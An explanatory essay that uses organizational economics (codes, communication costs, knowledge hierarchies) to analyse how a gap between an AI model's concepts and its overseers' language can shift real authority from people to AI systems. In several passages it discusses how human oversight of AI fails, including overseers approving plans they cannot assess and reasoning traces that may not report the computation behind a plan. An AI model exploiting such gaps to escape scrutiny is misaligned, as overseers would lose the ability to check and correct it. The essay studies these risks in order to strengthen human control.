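# Communication costs, organizational codes and human authority over AI systems

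## How can a language gap move authority from people to AI systems?

Communication costs are the time and effort people spend passing on what they know, plus the information lost along the way. Economists use them to explain part of how firms are organized, such as why a department has its own jargon and why one person decides for many. The same costs arise when a person supervises an AI system. They may be unusually high because the system can be better at the task than its supervisor and nobody taught it to classify things the way she does.

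Suppose that a manager at a distribution company has an hour to decide whether to approve an AI system's winter plan, which empties two of the company's nine warehouses. When she looks up the reasons for choosing those two, she finds that they rest on a grouping of customers that the system formed in training. It puts a few hospitals, a chain of garden centers and a brewery together, apparently because their orders shift together under conditions that no company report tracks. She and her staff talk about the business in terms of regions, product lines and late suppliers, none of which appear in the reasons. She has no word for what these customers have in common, but the system's earlier plans mostly worked.

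She can study the grouping until she understands it, which might take a week. She can pay someone to translate it into terms she knows, without being sure what the translation left out. She can reject the plan and forgo any savings, or she can sign it. Signing is by far the easiest to do within the hour, and the file will show that a human approved the plan.

It is less clear whether the manager decided anything. *Authority inside the firm* (Baudry and Tinel, 2004) adopts a definition of authority proposed in 1951 by Herbert Simon, a founder of the study of decision-making in organizations. Under this definition, a boss has authority over a worker if the worker permits the boss to select what the worker will do. If the manager lets the system's output determine which plan the company follows, then by this definition she has accepted the system's authority, whatever the organization chart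 shows. Baudry and Tinel argue that an employer's authority over an employee comes in degrees. The same presumably holds here, so a manager who approves nine plans without scrutiny but examines the tenth closely has kept some of her authority.

### Arrow on codes and authority

The economist Kenneth Arrow supplied the main ideas for thinking about her position. His 1974 book *The Limits of Organization* treated organizations as a way around the limits of what one person can take in. *Information and Economic Behavior* (Arrow 1973), a lecture to Swedish industrialists, had already set out much of the reasoning. Arrow started from the claim that people's capacity to absorb signals will stay limited however good the technology gets. An organization can take in more by adding people who each watch a different part of the world, but somebody then has to combine what they learn. If everyone passed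 on everything, the organization would handle more information than the same people working alone, so it saves effort only if its members pass on summaries. In statistics, for example, two numbers, an estimate and a measure of its reliability, sometimes carry everything useful in a long list of observations.

Summaries need a code, a specialized shared language that lets members of a group communicate with little effort and that outsiders must learn or have translated. Arrow used the word broadly, for all the conventional signals and forms that people in an organization have to learn. This learning is an investment that people cannot resell. Once they have made it, keeping the old code takes them less effort than learning a new one, even after conditions have changed, so a firm can end up with a way of communicating that it would never choose if it were starting again. David (1994), in *Why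 Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compares codes with durable capital goods for this reason, and uses the comparison to explain why the past influences organizations so strongly.

A code also discards information, which is part of its purpose. In *Language and economic organization*, Warglien quotes Arrow's remark that "much of the information received is irrelevant" and warns that facts the code has no place for may never reach the people who decide, and that what counts as relevant can change after the code is established. The manager's reports have this problem. Region and product line were good enough categories for years, so nobody tracked whatever connects the brewery to the hospitals.

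Laboratory evidence supports the claim that codes are particular to the people who built them. In experiments that Warglien reviews, Weber and Camerer had pairs of people identify pictures of office scenes to each other. The pairs developed short private descriptions and got faster. When the experimenters matched people from different pairs, performance broke down. However, Selten and Warglien found that pairs who kept meeting new figures tended to develop something like a grammar, with rules that also covered figures they had never seen. An outsider can learn a rule more easily than a list of nicknames, so a code's internal order should greatly affect how much effort it takes to translate.

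Arrow explains authority by the same communication costs. He observed that in nearly every organization of any size, some people make decisions and others carry them out. *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, a survey by Garicano and Prat (2011), summarizes his reason: people gain by working together, but exchanging information is costly, and authority reduces how much they have to exchange. Suppose ten people each know one fact that bears on a shared decision. If each tells every other, they send 90 messages. If nine report to the tenth, who decides and sends each of them an instruction, they send only 18. The nine don't have to understand the decision, but the tenth has to understand their reports.

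The manager does not meet that last condition. If the system already holds the information and she cannot read its summary, routing the decision through her adds a step without improving the decision. The argument for giving her authority then becomes an argument for giving it to the system. This extends Arrow's argument, but he was concerned with more than saving messages. He also held that organizations must balance the power of decision makers against their obligations to those who carry the decisions out. The warehouse staff can hold the manager to account, which is a reason to keep her in charge even where she slows decisions down.

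A language gap can move authority from people to AI systems without anyone having bad intentions. Garicano and Prat distinguish two obstacles that organizations face: members want different things, and talking, reading and thinking take effort even when everyone shares the same goal. The language gap is an obstacle of the second kind, so it would persist even if the AI system served the company's aims perfectly.

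### What a model learns

Most current AI systems are neural networks, made of simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights, adds them up and passes on a result. During training, a program runs examples through the network, scores the outputs and slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved the score. After enough rounds, the network performs well, and the numbers in its middle layers vary with things in the world, such as the language of a sentence or the chance that a customer will cancel an order. A pattern of numbers that stands for something in this way is called a representation.

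In ordinary training the score depends on the outputs and puts no condition on how the middle layers arrange the work. A little algebra shows how loose that leaves things. Let one layer turn an input *x* into *Ax*, and let the next turn that into *BAx*. Now pick any invertible matrix *R*, replace *A* with *RA*, and replace *B* with *BR*⁻¹. The output is *BR*⁻¹*RAx*, which equals *BAx*. The numbers in the middle may all have changed while the score stayed put, so the score gives no preference to the version whose units line up with a person's concepts. (Real networks put non-linear steps between layers, which narrows this freedom without removing it.)

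A model's concepts may still match human ones. Human writing is full of human concepts, and a model that predicts that writing well probably has to represent many of them. But training doesn't guarantee a match, and there is least reason to expect one where a model has learned to do something that people cannot do.

Looking at units one at a time is not much help either, because one unit often takes part in several concepts. A network typically has to represent more concepts than it has units, and concepts can share units because most concepts are absent from any given input. Suppose two units represent three concepts, using the directions (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), which are evenly spaced around a circle. When only the first concept is present, the units' values are (1, 0). We score each concept by multiplying these values by the matching numbers in its direction and adding the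 products. The first concept scores 1 and the other two score −½, so a rule that ignores negative scores gets the right answer. The first unit contributes to all three concepts, so it has no single meaning. Sharing causes problems when concepts occur together. If the first two are both present, the units' values are (½, √3/2), and each of those two concepts scores only ½.

The layers of a network have something like a code in Arrow's sense. Warglien points out that a code works only if both sender and receiver have adopted it. Training adjusts the earlier and later layers together, so they come to share the code, but the manager was neither sender nor receiver and did not adopt it.

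She has two main ways to understand what a model is doing. She can use interpretability methods, which explain a model's behavior from its internal workings, for instance by finding which direction in a layer corresponds to which concept. She can also read the model's reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, which is the text it writes while working on a problem and requires no special tools to read.

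However, familiar words can hide a language gap. *Language and the Theory of the Firm* (Crémer, Garicano and Prat, 2006), which turned Arrow's idea of a code into a formal model, describes an accident on April 14, 1994, when two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over the no-fly zone in Iraq and killed everyone aboard. The Air Force thought the word "aircraft" in an order restricting flights in the zone included helicopters, but the Army pilots thought it did not. So the fighter pilots expected no American helicopters there, and the Army pilots did not think they were breaking the order. This misunderstanding was one of several failures, and it was hard to notice because everybody could read the order. People who know they don't understand a message can look for a translator, a person or system that knows both codes, but these pilots had no reason to look for one. People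 who read an AI system's trace in plain English can misunderstand it in the same way. The trace may also not report the computation that produced the system's plan.

Formal authority is the right to decide. Real authority is effective control over the decision, and it usually goes to whoever has the information. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole built the standard economic model of the difference. The manager might lose real authority, but her formal authority looks safe. Baudry and Tinel trace an employer's authority to employment law and to ownership of the equipment that employees need, and a hard-to-read plan changes neither.

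### The argument and the evidence it needs

Call the person or body entitled to approve, correct or stop an AI system's decisions its overseer. The argument then runs as follows:

1. AI models use concepts that their overseers lack.
2. Translating those concepts into ones the overseers can use is costly.
3. Overseers' time is limited.
4. Therefore overseers approve what they cannot assess.

Establishing premise 1 requires evidence of a representation inside a model that the model demonstrably relies on and that experts in the field had no equivalent for. Superior performance is not enough, since a chess program could in principle win by applying ordinary chess ideas faster and more consistently than people do.

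Premise 2 concerns the size of the translation cost, which is the time, effort and lost information involved in turning a model's concepts into ones its overseer can use. The relevant evidence comes from timed experiments on people and from tests of interpretability tools and reasoning traces that measure lost information as well as time. Economics has no ready-made unit for this cost. Heller, Starr and Starrett (1986), in *Information, Communication, and Organization*, list measuring information costs among the problems that Arrow set for others to work on.

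Few people would dispute premise 3 by itself, and Arrow thought the limit on human attention was permanent. The more important question is how premise 3 combines with premise 2, and the useful evidence on this comes from models of hierarchies and records of overseers' workloads. If an overseer has *T* hours for *n* decisions and each takes *t* hours to translate, she can assess at most a share *T*/(*nt*) of them. With 40 hours, 100 plans and two hours per plan, that is 20 percent. A tool that halves the translation time raises the share to 40 percent. But if the company responds by running 200 plans through the system, the share falls back to 20 percent, so faster translation could leave overseers no better placed than before.

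The argument assumes that the manager cannot simply reject every plan she does not understand, either because doing so has serious drawbacks or because her superiors discourage it. It also assumes that she must understand the reasons for a plan to assess it, but people routinely manage without such understanding. Patients, for example, cannot check a physician's advice. Arrow thought it was probably no coincidence that ethical constraints are so strong in the professions, where clients know too little to enforce a contract and rely on the professional's ethics instead. Approving a plan without understanding it can therefore be sensible if some safeguard gives people reason to trust the advice. Whether an AI system's plan has a comparable safeguard is a separate question from how readable the plan is.

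The manager also cannot easily protect herself by attaching conditions to her approval. Arrow credits Roy Radner with the principle that a contract can depend on a condition only if both parties can observe it. She cannot usefully approve the plan "for as long as the brewery's group holds together" if she cannot tell whether it does. She can make her approval depend on delivery times and costs, which she observes, but these may reveal a mistake only after the warehouses are empty.

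The most direct evidence on the conclusion comes from overseers at work. Researchers can give people some plans known to be bad and count how many they reject, with and without an explanation. This is more informative than a high approval rate, which proves little because a good system produces plans that should be approved.

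## How does an organization choose a common language, and what does it give up?

The warehouse manager and the AI system sort the same customers into different groups. Departments of ordinary firms have a milder version of this problem. Crémer and colleagues developed a theory of it that shows how much a group loses when it has to use a language made for someone else's work. The theory is about salespeople and engineers, but much of its arithmetic also applies to overseers and AI systems.

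### The best code for two people

A salesman meets clients, each with one problem from a finite list, and passes the problem on to an engineer who can solve it. The salesman can learn at most *K* words, so if the list has more than *K* problems, some words have to stand for several of them. In the theory, a code divides the list into at most *K* groups, with one word per group and every problem in exactly one group (a partition). The engineer learns from the word which group the problem belongs to, but he still has to find out which problem it is, and the effort this takes is called the diagnosis cost. Crémer and colleagues compare the engineer to a specialist reading a family doctor's referral, who needs longer to find out what is wrong when the referral is vaguer.

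Let *n*ₖ be the number of problems that word *k* covers, *p*ₖ the probability that the salesman uses it, and *d*(*n*) the cost of picking out the right problem among *n*. The expected diagnosis cost is then

*D* = Σ *p*ₖ *d*(*n*ₖ),

and the best code is the one with the lowest *D*.

The best code has precise words for frequent events and vague words for rare ones. If a broad word covered a more frequent event than a narrower word did, swapping the two events would leave both words as broad as before but make the more frequent event easier to diagnose, so the original code could not have been the best. *Codes in Organizations* (Crémer, Garicano and Prat, 2003), an earlier draft of the theory, uses this result to find the best code. It fixes the sizes of the groups of events that share a word, puts the most frequent events in the smallest groups, and then compares the results for different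 sizes.

For example, take four events, three words and *d*(*n*) = *n*. Group A meets the events with probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Two events have to share a word, and A should choose events 3 and 4. Its cost is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. Pairing events 2 and 4 instead would raise the cost to 1.5. Group B meets the same events with probabilities 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, so it should pair events 1 and 2, and its cost is also 1.2.

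Codes work best where events are predictable. If all four events were equally likely, the best three-word code would cost 1.5. A single word for everything costs 4 whatever the probabilities, so going from one word to three saves group A 2.8 but saves a group with equally likely events only 2.5. A fourth word would save A just 0.2 and the other group 0.5. Crémer and colleagues prove a general version of this. Overseers of a system that does many unfamiliar tasks are presumably more like the second group, so they will gain less from a basic vocabulary and more from adding words to it.

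The theory ignores how much is at stake in each event. The 2003 draft uses the example of Dutch weather, where "hurricane" is a narrow word that people seldom need. If only frequency mattered, the Dutch should probably drop it and use one vague word for all their rare weather. They presumably keep it because hurricanes matter a great deal. Ignoring the stakes is a serious omission for oversight, because a code designed for everyday efficiency will describe rare events most vaguely, and those are often the events overseers most need to hear about.

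### Why sharing a code costs something

Suppose groups A and B now report to the same engineer, who can also learn only *K* words. Crémer and colleagues prove that it is then never optimal for the groups to use dialects, their term for partly different codes that each suit one group's work. The engineer would have to learn both codes, and in the example two different codes fit into three words only if one group has a single word for everything and the other has two words. The cost is then 4 for the first group and at least 2 for the second, so the average is at least 3 if they report equally often. If both groups use the same three-word code, the average is 1.5.

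The general proof takes the narrowest word that only one group uses and gives it to the other group. The engineer already knows it, so he has nothing extra to learn, and the other group can now describe some events more precisely. Repeating this step eventually makes the two codes identical.

Crémer and colleagues admit that this result is too strong to describe real firms. If the engineer can learn more words than the salespeople, the two sales groups should share some words and each keep a few of their own. In the example, an engineer who knew six words could take each group's reports in its own code, at a cost of 1.2 for both groups. But he would be learning six words to talk about four events, so it is not surprising that organizations rarely ask this of many people.

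A common code serves each group worse than its own code would, or at best equally well. When A and B report equally often, every event has a probability of 0.25 overall, so any three-word code costs 1.5 on average, compared with 1.2 for separate codes. Write *D\**(*f*) for the cost of the best code when events have the probabilities *f*, and let *a* be the share of reports that come from A. Then

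*D\**(*a f*ᴀ + (1 − *a*) *f*ʙ) ≥ *a D\**(*f*ᴀ) + (1 − *a*) *D\**(*f*ʙ).

Each group could have chosen the common code for itself, so its own best code must be at least as good for that group. According to Crémer and colleagues, this still holds if the diagnosis cost depends on which events share a word as well as on how many do.

The loss is smaller when the groups do similar work. If A's probabilities were 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and B's were the reverse, separate codes would cost 1.4 and the common code would still cost 1.5. Separate codes are less useful here because neither group has events that dominate its work.

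### Overseers and a model

Now let A be the overseers and B an AI model. The overseers have separate words for events 1 and 2, which they deal with most often, and a single word for events 3 and 4. The model deals mostly with events 3 and 4. If it reports in the overseers' code, it has to use their vague word four times out of five, and the diagnosis required averages 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8 per report. The average would be 1.2 if the overseers knew the model's own code and it reported in that, so using their code means they do 50 percent more diagnosis.

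They could also learn the model's code, or both sides could use a compromise that pairs event 1 with event 3.

| Shared code | Cost of overseers' events | Cost of model's events | Average if each supplies half | Average if the model supplies three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers' code | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.65 |
| Model's code | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| Compromise | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

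When each side supplies half the events, insisting on the human code costs nothing overall. It only changes whose events are hard to describe. When the model supplies three quarters of them, its own code is the cheapest. This follows from a general result of the theory, that the best common code is the one that suits the pooled frequency of events. So a company that gives more and more of its work to an AI model, and chooses its language purely to save diagnosis, would move towards a language that suits its people less and less. (The calculation leaves out the effort of learning the new code, which would slow this down.)

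### Separate codes, a common code or a translator

Groups only need to understand each other if they gain something from working together. Crémer and colleagues consider two services, each with its own salesman and engineer, that can serve clients the other has no capacity for. Suppose each salesman has either no clients or two clients each day, with equal probability, and each engineer can serve one client a day. Working separately, the two services serve an average of one client a day in total. If an idle engineer can take the other service's second client, the average rises to 1.5, and a third of those clients go to the other service's engineer.

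One way to make this possible is a common code. Another is to hire a translator, who hears a problem in one service's code, works out exactly what it is and restates it in the other's. But the translator can only use words that the receiving engineer knows. If she passes event 3 to A's engineer, she has to use A's vague word for events 3 and 4, even though she knows which of the two it is. With a translator, two thirds of the clients cost 1.2 each and one third cost 1.8, for an average of 1.4. Similarly, even a translator who understood an AI model perfectly could only describe it to its overseers in words they know.

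Suppose each client brings in 1 minus λ times the diagnosis cost, where λ measures how expensive diagnosis is. Suppose also that the translator costs 0.05 a day.

| Form | Clients per day | Average diagnosis cost | Profit per day | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common code | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 − 2.25λ | λ is below 1/3 |
| Translator | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.45 − 2.1λ | λ is between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Separate codes | 1 | 1.2 | 1 − 1.2λ | λ is above 1/2 |

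Crémer and colleagues prove that this order holds generally if the translator is cheap enough. In the example, a translator who costs more than about 0.07 is never worth hiring. A common code is never best if translation is free, which might matter if AI systems can translate. A common code becomes more attractive relative to separate codes when the gains from cooperation are larger or the two groups' work is more alike.

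With separate codes, people and the model would each do their own work, and nobody would check the model's reasons. Separate codes are sometimes the best choice under the theory, but this is a weak argument for leaving AI systems unsupervised, because the theory measures success by clients served and gives no weight to human control.

The theory also leaves out authority, although Crémer and colleagues call the form with a translator a hierarchy. The superior in that hierarchy translates but gives no orders. She would have no reason to overrule anyone, because the theory leaves out incentives and everyone in it wants the same thing. No salesman, for example, picks a vague word to hide a mistake. So the theory can help estimate how much work it takes an overseer to understand a report, but not whether the report is honest or whether she will keep control of the decision.

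The model predicts that firms will need fewer superiors who act as translators when searching becomes easier, because receivers can then quickly look up what the sender of a vague message must have meant. In the example, if λ falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the firm should replace its translator with a common code. Crémer and colleagues use this to explain why companies were centralizing their information while pushing decisions down to lower levels.

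Their main examples are Microsoft and the B-2 bomber. In 1994, each of Microsoft's business units had its own financial categories, and the company's 18 staff databases all classified people differently. Robert Herbold, then its chief operating officer, recalled that managers' answers to questions about headcount were "poetic". After Microsoft introduced common categories, managers could read each other's figures and act on them directly. The four companies that designed the B-2 shared one engineering database with strict rules for describing parts, which reduced their need for a central authority to coordinate them.

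These cases fit the theory but don't establish it. Herbold had helped run the change he described, and the manager of the German unit objected that its old system captured important details of the German business. Crémer and colleagues also cite studies finding that firms with more information technology tend to decentralize more, but they concede that this correlation doesn't show that common codes are the cause. If their theory is right, people who mainly carry information between groups have the most exposed jobs. An overseer who does little more than relay an AI system's output to the rest of the company is in much the same position.

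### What happens when people with different codes have to work together

In the theory, people switch to a new code instantly and without effort. In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (2003), Weber and Camerer ran an experiment to measure how long the switch takes. Each "firm" was two students, a manager and an employee, with the same 16 pictures of offices. The manager knew which eight pictures to select and in what order, and had to describe them to the employee. Both earned more the faster they finished. After 20 rounds, the experimenters merged two firms. For 10 more rounds, a manager from one firm described pictures to her old partner and to someone from the other firm at the same time. They ran 11 such sessions.

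The first round took 249 seconds on average, and the twentieth took 48. By then one pair had shortened a long description of three people looking at charts on computer screens to "PowerPoint". The first round after the merger took 130 seconds, and the first five averaged 111, compared with 52 for the last five before the merger. All 11 sessions got slower. Group size doesn't explain the slowdown, because five groups that had three members from the start were as fast as the pairs.

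The manager's old partner also slowed down, to between 111 and 119 seconds in the first three rounds. He knew the old names, but he had to wait while the manager explained them to the new employee. One pair had called a picture "Uday Rao" because a man in it looked like one of their professors, and the new employee had never heard of Rao. If an AI system has to make its work clear to an outsider, the people and programs that already understand the work may also have to wait.

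Most of the loss was temporary. In the last five rounds the merged groups averaged 61 seconds, somewhat slower than before the merger. Crémer and colleagues cite a later experiment in which merged groups eventually did as well as groups that had not merged. People can overcome a difference in codes with practice, at least when the code is a list of names for 16 pictures that everyone can see. The newcomer could ask whether a picture had a cupboard in the background and check for himself. An overseer may have no comparable way to look at what a model's concept refers to.

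People mostly underestimated the loss, even though they had the full record of both firms' times. They expected the merged groups to average 69 seconds over the ten rounds, but the groups averaged 86, and 33 of the 43 forecasts were too optimistic. People also tended to blame each other. Employees who joined another firm rated their old manager 6.7 out of 9 and their new one 4.8.

*Code Creation in Endogenous Merger Experiments* (Feiler and Camerer, 2010), the published version of the later experiment, shows more clearly who makes this mistake. Subjects bid the extra payment they would want for joining a merged group, and the two lowest bidders joined. The bids as a whole were fairly accurate about the cost of merging, but the bids of those who joined were too optimistic. If the same goes for companies, the first to adopt an AI system will tend to be those that most underestimate how hard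 it is to understand.

The experiments and the theory deal with different costs. Camerer and Weber (2003), in *Organizational codes in the lab*, an unfinished draft, point out that their subjects easily gave each of up to 24 pictures its own name, so they didn't need vague words. The subjects' delays came from learning other people's names for things. In the theory, diagnosis cost comes from vague words and remains after everyone has learned the code. An overseer would probably face both costs.

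### When both sides use the same word

The theory assumes that the receiver knows which events a word covers. Suppose instead that A and B both call their broad word "other", but A uses it for events 3 and 4, and B uses it for events 1 and 2. If the model reports "other" in B's sense and the overseers read it in A's, they will investigate events 3 and 4, neither of which happened. Besides searching longer, they may settle on the wrong event and never find out.

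When US fighters shot down two Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq in 1994, the Army and the Air Force differed on the meaning of other terms besides "aircraft". Crémer and colleagues, relying on a book by Scott Snook, report that AOR, for "area of responsibility", meant the area outside northern Iraq to the Army and the area inside it to the Air Force. The radar plane's crew thought they were responsible for airplanes but not helicopters. The services also interpreted the rules for electronic friend-or-foe signals differently, so the helicopters appeared hostile.

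Simulations suggest that this kind of mismatch is the worst. In *Separated by a Common Language*, Koçak and Puranam (2022) studied how groups with different codes arrive at a shared one. According to a summary from Goizueta Business School, where Koçak works, giving up an old code was harder than learning a new one. The most severe problems arose when the groups attached the same labels to different things, and recovery was likely to be hardest for groups that had formed their codes in different environments but from a common set of labels. The agents were simulated, but the last case seems similar to that of an AI model that learned its words from human writing and its task from data that no person has studied.

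### Who chooses the code

Crémer and colleagues say a key assumption is that the organization decides which code its members use. Microsoft, for example, could order its units to adopt common categories. A company that buys an AI model can tell it which words to use in its reports, but training, usually done at another company, has already determined the representations the model works with.

Wernerfelt (2004), in *Organizational Languages*, drops the assumption that anyone designs the code. In his theory, as Warglien summarizes it, team members want the same outcome, each has private information about the value of resources, and communication is costly. Wernerfelt looks for stable codes, meaning that no member gains by changing how he or she communicates if the others don't change. There are several such codes, and some are inefficient. Different groups may also keep different codes indefinitely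 if coordination within each group matters more than coordination between them. So people and AI systems may not end up with a language that serves both well, even if they have no conflict of interest.

In the 2003 draft by Crémer and colleagues, when groups adopt codes one after another, the common code favors whichever group adopted first. The B-2 code, for instance, closely resembled the one already used by Northrop, one of the four companies. With AI, people are the early adopters, since human language came first and models learn from it. This should help keep human words in AI systems' reports, even where those words suit the systems' work badly.

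The draft also finds that there will be too few common codes when each group decides for itself, because each group ignores what others gain from its effort. A developer that made its model's concepts easier for people to follow would bear the expense, while much of the benefit would go to overseers at other companies. Developers may therefore do less of this than would be worthwhile overall.

The theory also fits AI badly because it gives the people who send reports and the people who act on them the same limit of *K* words. Only the translator, whom the firm hires at extra cost, can learn more. An AI model trained on human writing can use both the human code and its own, and its vocabulary is far larger than any overseer's. Crémer and colleagues remark that if people differed in ability, the firm should give the engineer's job, and more generally the superior's, to whoever can learn the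 most words. Applied to an overseer and an AI model, this rule would make the model the superior, though in this theory a superior only translates for the others.

Each message in the theory is a single word, but a model that knows the human code can write a paragraph. It could report the nearest human word, "event 3 or 4", and then add the details that distinguish the two events. The overseers would spend more time reading and less time on diagnosis, and the figure of 1.8 would be an overestimate.

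It is too low if the overseers cannot tell the two events apart. Crémer and colleagues assume that the engineer can always identify the problem eventually and that doing so is always worth the effort. The warehouse manager might study her customer records for a week and still not see what the brewery and the hospitals have in common. She would then need to learn a new concept before she could understand from any report what the system had found.

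## How does limited communication bandwidth shape a hierarchy?

Even an overseer who had learned all of a model's concepts could read only a limited number of reports in a day. Economists use this limit to explain why organizations have levels, how many people one manager can supervise and which problems reach her. Their best-known theory puts the person who knows most at the top, so only some of its conclusions apply when a human oversees a more capable AI system.

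### Reading takes time

In a model that Roy Radner published in 1993, which Garicano and Prat review, an organization has to combine many figures into one result, such as a total. Reading a figure takes one period. Reading a colleague's report also takes one period, however many figures it summarizes. With four figures, the organization could work in three ways:

| Arrangement | Periods until the result | Total reading time | Periods before a new batch can start |
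|---|---|---|---|
| One person reads everything | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two people read, and one also combines | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Two people read, and a superior combines | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Radner looked for the arrangement with the least delay, which here is the second. In larger versions, even the top manager reads some raw data and takes reports from people several levels below her, since she would otherwise sit waiting. Bolton and Dewatripont (1994) assumed instead that new data keep arriving and that people work faster when they concentrate on one kind. But each specialist adds a report that somebody else has to read. The best arrangement then looks more like an ordinary pyramid, as in the last row, where the superior reads only reports.

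Adding readers makes a big job faster but increases the total reading time. One person needs 1,024 periods to add up 1,024 figures. If 1,024 people read one figure each and then combine subtotals in pairs, they finish in 11 periods but spend a total of 2,047 periods reading. Hiring more reviewers may not help a company supervise an AI system in the same way, because Radner's result applies to tasks that people can split up and recombine without losing anything, and the reasons for the warehouse plan may not be like that. If nine assistants each read one warehouse's records, none of them would notice that a brewery's orders in one region rise and fall with a hospital's in another, unless somebody had told them to look.

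In a model of managerial attention by Geanakoplos and Milgrom (1991), managers allocate resources to units whose costs they don't fully know. The error in a manager's estimate is inversely proportional to her ability multiplied by the time she spends, so a manager who is half as able needs twice as long to be equally accurate. An overseer who has to translate everything she reads is in much the same position as the less able manager. When managers are unproductive, the firm in the model employs few of them, because they don't earn back their wages. If translation takes a lot of time, a cost-minimizing company could therefore have fewer overseers as well as slower ones.

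### Passing up the hard problems

Radner's managers can all understand whatever they read, but in Garicano's theory of knowledge hierarchies (2000), people differ in which problems they can solve, and nobody can tell in advance who will be able to solve a given one. So workers try each problem first and pass the ones they can't solve up to managers. Workers learn to solve the common problems, and managers learn to solve the exceptions. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, said in 1924 that routine details never reached him and that he worked on exceptions.

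The theory explains why a specialist in exceptions is useful. Suppose learning to solve one kind of problem costs 1 percent of the value of a finished task. Someone working alone should learn it only if it comes up in at least 1 percent of her tasks. A manager with 50 workers can use the same knowledge on all of their tasks, so she should learn it if it comes up in at least 0.02 percent of them. If *f*(*z*) is the frequency of problem *z* and *c* is the cost of learning it, a person working alone learns problems until *f*(*z*) = *c*, and a manager of *n* workers learns them until *n f*(*z*) = *c*.

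The manager's time limits how many workers she can help. Let *q* be the share of problems that workers pass up, and let *h* be the helping cost, the part of her time that each question takes. (The unit is the time a worker spends on one task.) She pays *h* whether or not she knows the answer. If questions fill her time exactly, then *nhq* = 1, so her span of control, the number of workers she can supervise, is

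*n* = 1/(*hq*).

If workers pass 20 percent of their problems up to a manager and each question takes a tenth of a unit of her time, she can supervise 50 people. If each question takes half a unit, she can supervise only 10.

If she can solve a share *r* of the problems that reach her, she adds *nqr* = *r*/*h* solved problems per unit of time. If she solves 90 percent of them, for example, she adds 9 when *h* is 0.1 and 1.8 when *h* is 0.5. Working alone she would solve at most one, so the hierarchy is worthwhile in both cases, but the gain is much smaller when *h* is 0.5.

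### Cheaper knowledge and cheaper communication

Garicano's theory predicts opposite effects from two kinds of technology that people often treat as one. If knowledge becomes easier to acquire, for example through software that gives staff better data about the business, workers learn more, ask less and settle more problems themselves. If communication becomes easier, workers learn less and ask more, so more problems go to the top.

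Bloom, Garicano, Sadun and Van Reenen (2014) studied this with detailed data on plants in several countries, and Garicano and Prat report that the results agreed with the theory. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) also summarizes the 2014 paper as finding that information technology decentralizes firms and communication technology centralizes them. If this carries over to AI, giving the bottom level a capable AI system should move decisions down, because the system brings knowledge to that level. An interpretability tool that makes the system's questions quicker to understand should move decisions back up. But the plants had people at every level, so the evidence doesn't show that the second effect would be strong enough to offset the first.

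Faster communication can also reduce the number of people a manager can supervise. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) models AI that helps experts answer workers' questions faster, though dealing with the AI's hallucinations, its confident false statements, takes up some of the time saved. The share of problems workers learn to solve is proportional to the time a question takes, so they learn less when help is quicker. If they learn to solve 65 percent of problems when a question takes 0.8 units of time, an expert can supervise 3.6 workers. At 0.6 units, workers solve only 49 percent and she can supervise 3.3, because the extra questions outweigh the time saved on each. At 0.2 units, she can supervise 6. A modest improvement in explanations might likewise leave overseers with more work, if the company reacts by sending them more cases.

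### When the overseer knows less

In Garicano's theory, the manager is at the top because she can solve problems that her workers cannot. But when a human oversees a more capable AI system, the human at the top has the right to decide even though the knowledge is at the bottom.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) ranks people and AI on a single scale of knowledge, so that anyone higher up can solve every problem that those below can. If the AI can solve a share *a* of all problems and a manager can solve a larger share *z*, she solves (*z* − *a*)/(1 − *a*) of the problems the AI passes up. Suppose *a* = 0.85 and each problem passed up takes *h* = 0.5 units of her time. A manager who can solve 95 percent of problems can then supervise about 13 AI agents and adds 1.33 solved problems per unit of time, compared with 0.95 if she worked alone. One who can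 solve 90 percent adds only 0.67 and would do better alone. Someone who knows less than the AI adds nothing as a supervisor.

This last result doesn't depend on *h*. Even if understanding the AI took almost no time, a person who knew less than the AI in every respect could not solve any problem that it couldn't. Making AI systems easier to understand would therefore not be enough to justify putting her at the top for Garicano's reasons. In the model, people who know less than the AI either work alone or become workers who pass their hard problems up, and some of these workers pass them to the AI. Ide and Talamàs assume throughout that the AI knows less than the most knowledgeable humans, so there is always someone for it to report to.

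They also assume that a question costs the same *h* whether a person or an AI asks or answers it, with no extra cost for translation. A translation cost would make human supervision less attractive. If it raised *h* from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the person who can solve 95 percent would add only 0.83 and should stop supervising.

The same model compares AI that can do whole tasks with AI that can only give advice, perhaps because regulators insist on it. Restricting AI to advice lowers total output but helps the least knowledgeable people most. Even under this restriction, people may have formal authority over their work while the AI adviser has much of the real authority. Someone who takes a hard problem to the adviser carries out a solution she could not have found, and the model has no step in which she checks it.

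### When each side knows something different

A single scale of knowledge is a strong assumption, because current AI systems are better than people at some things and worse at others. In a second model, from *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2024) give knowledge two dimensions. The AI is ahead in one and the human in the other, and solving a problem alone requires enough of both. The AI tries every problem first and refers the ones it can't solve to a human.

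A human overseer can know less than an AI system in total and still be worth consulting. Suppose that out of 100 problems, both can solve 40, only the AI can solve 30, only the human can solve 10 and neither can solve 20. The AI solves 70 and refers the other 30 to the human. She could solve only 50 of the 100 herself, but she can solve 10 of the 30 referred to her, which would otherwise go unsolved.

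Whether she should spend her time this way depends on how long each referral takes. Ide and Talamàs assume that it takes a full unit of time, the same as a new problem. In that case the hierarchy is worthwhile only if she solves a larger share of the AI's failures than of problems chosen at random. Here she solves 33 percent of the failures and 50 percent of random problems, so it isn't worthwhile. If each referral instead takes only the helping cost *h*, she adds 0.33/*h*, which is more than 0.5 when *h* is below two thirds. So translation time does matter when each side has knowledge that the other lacks.

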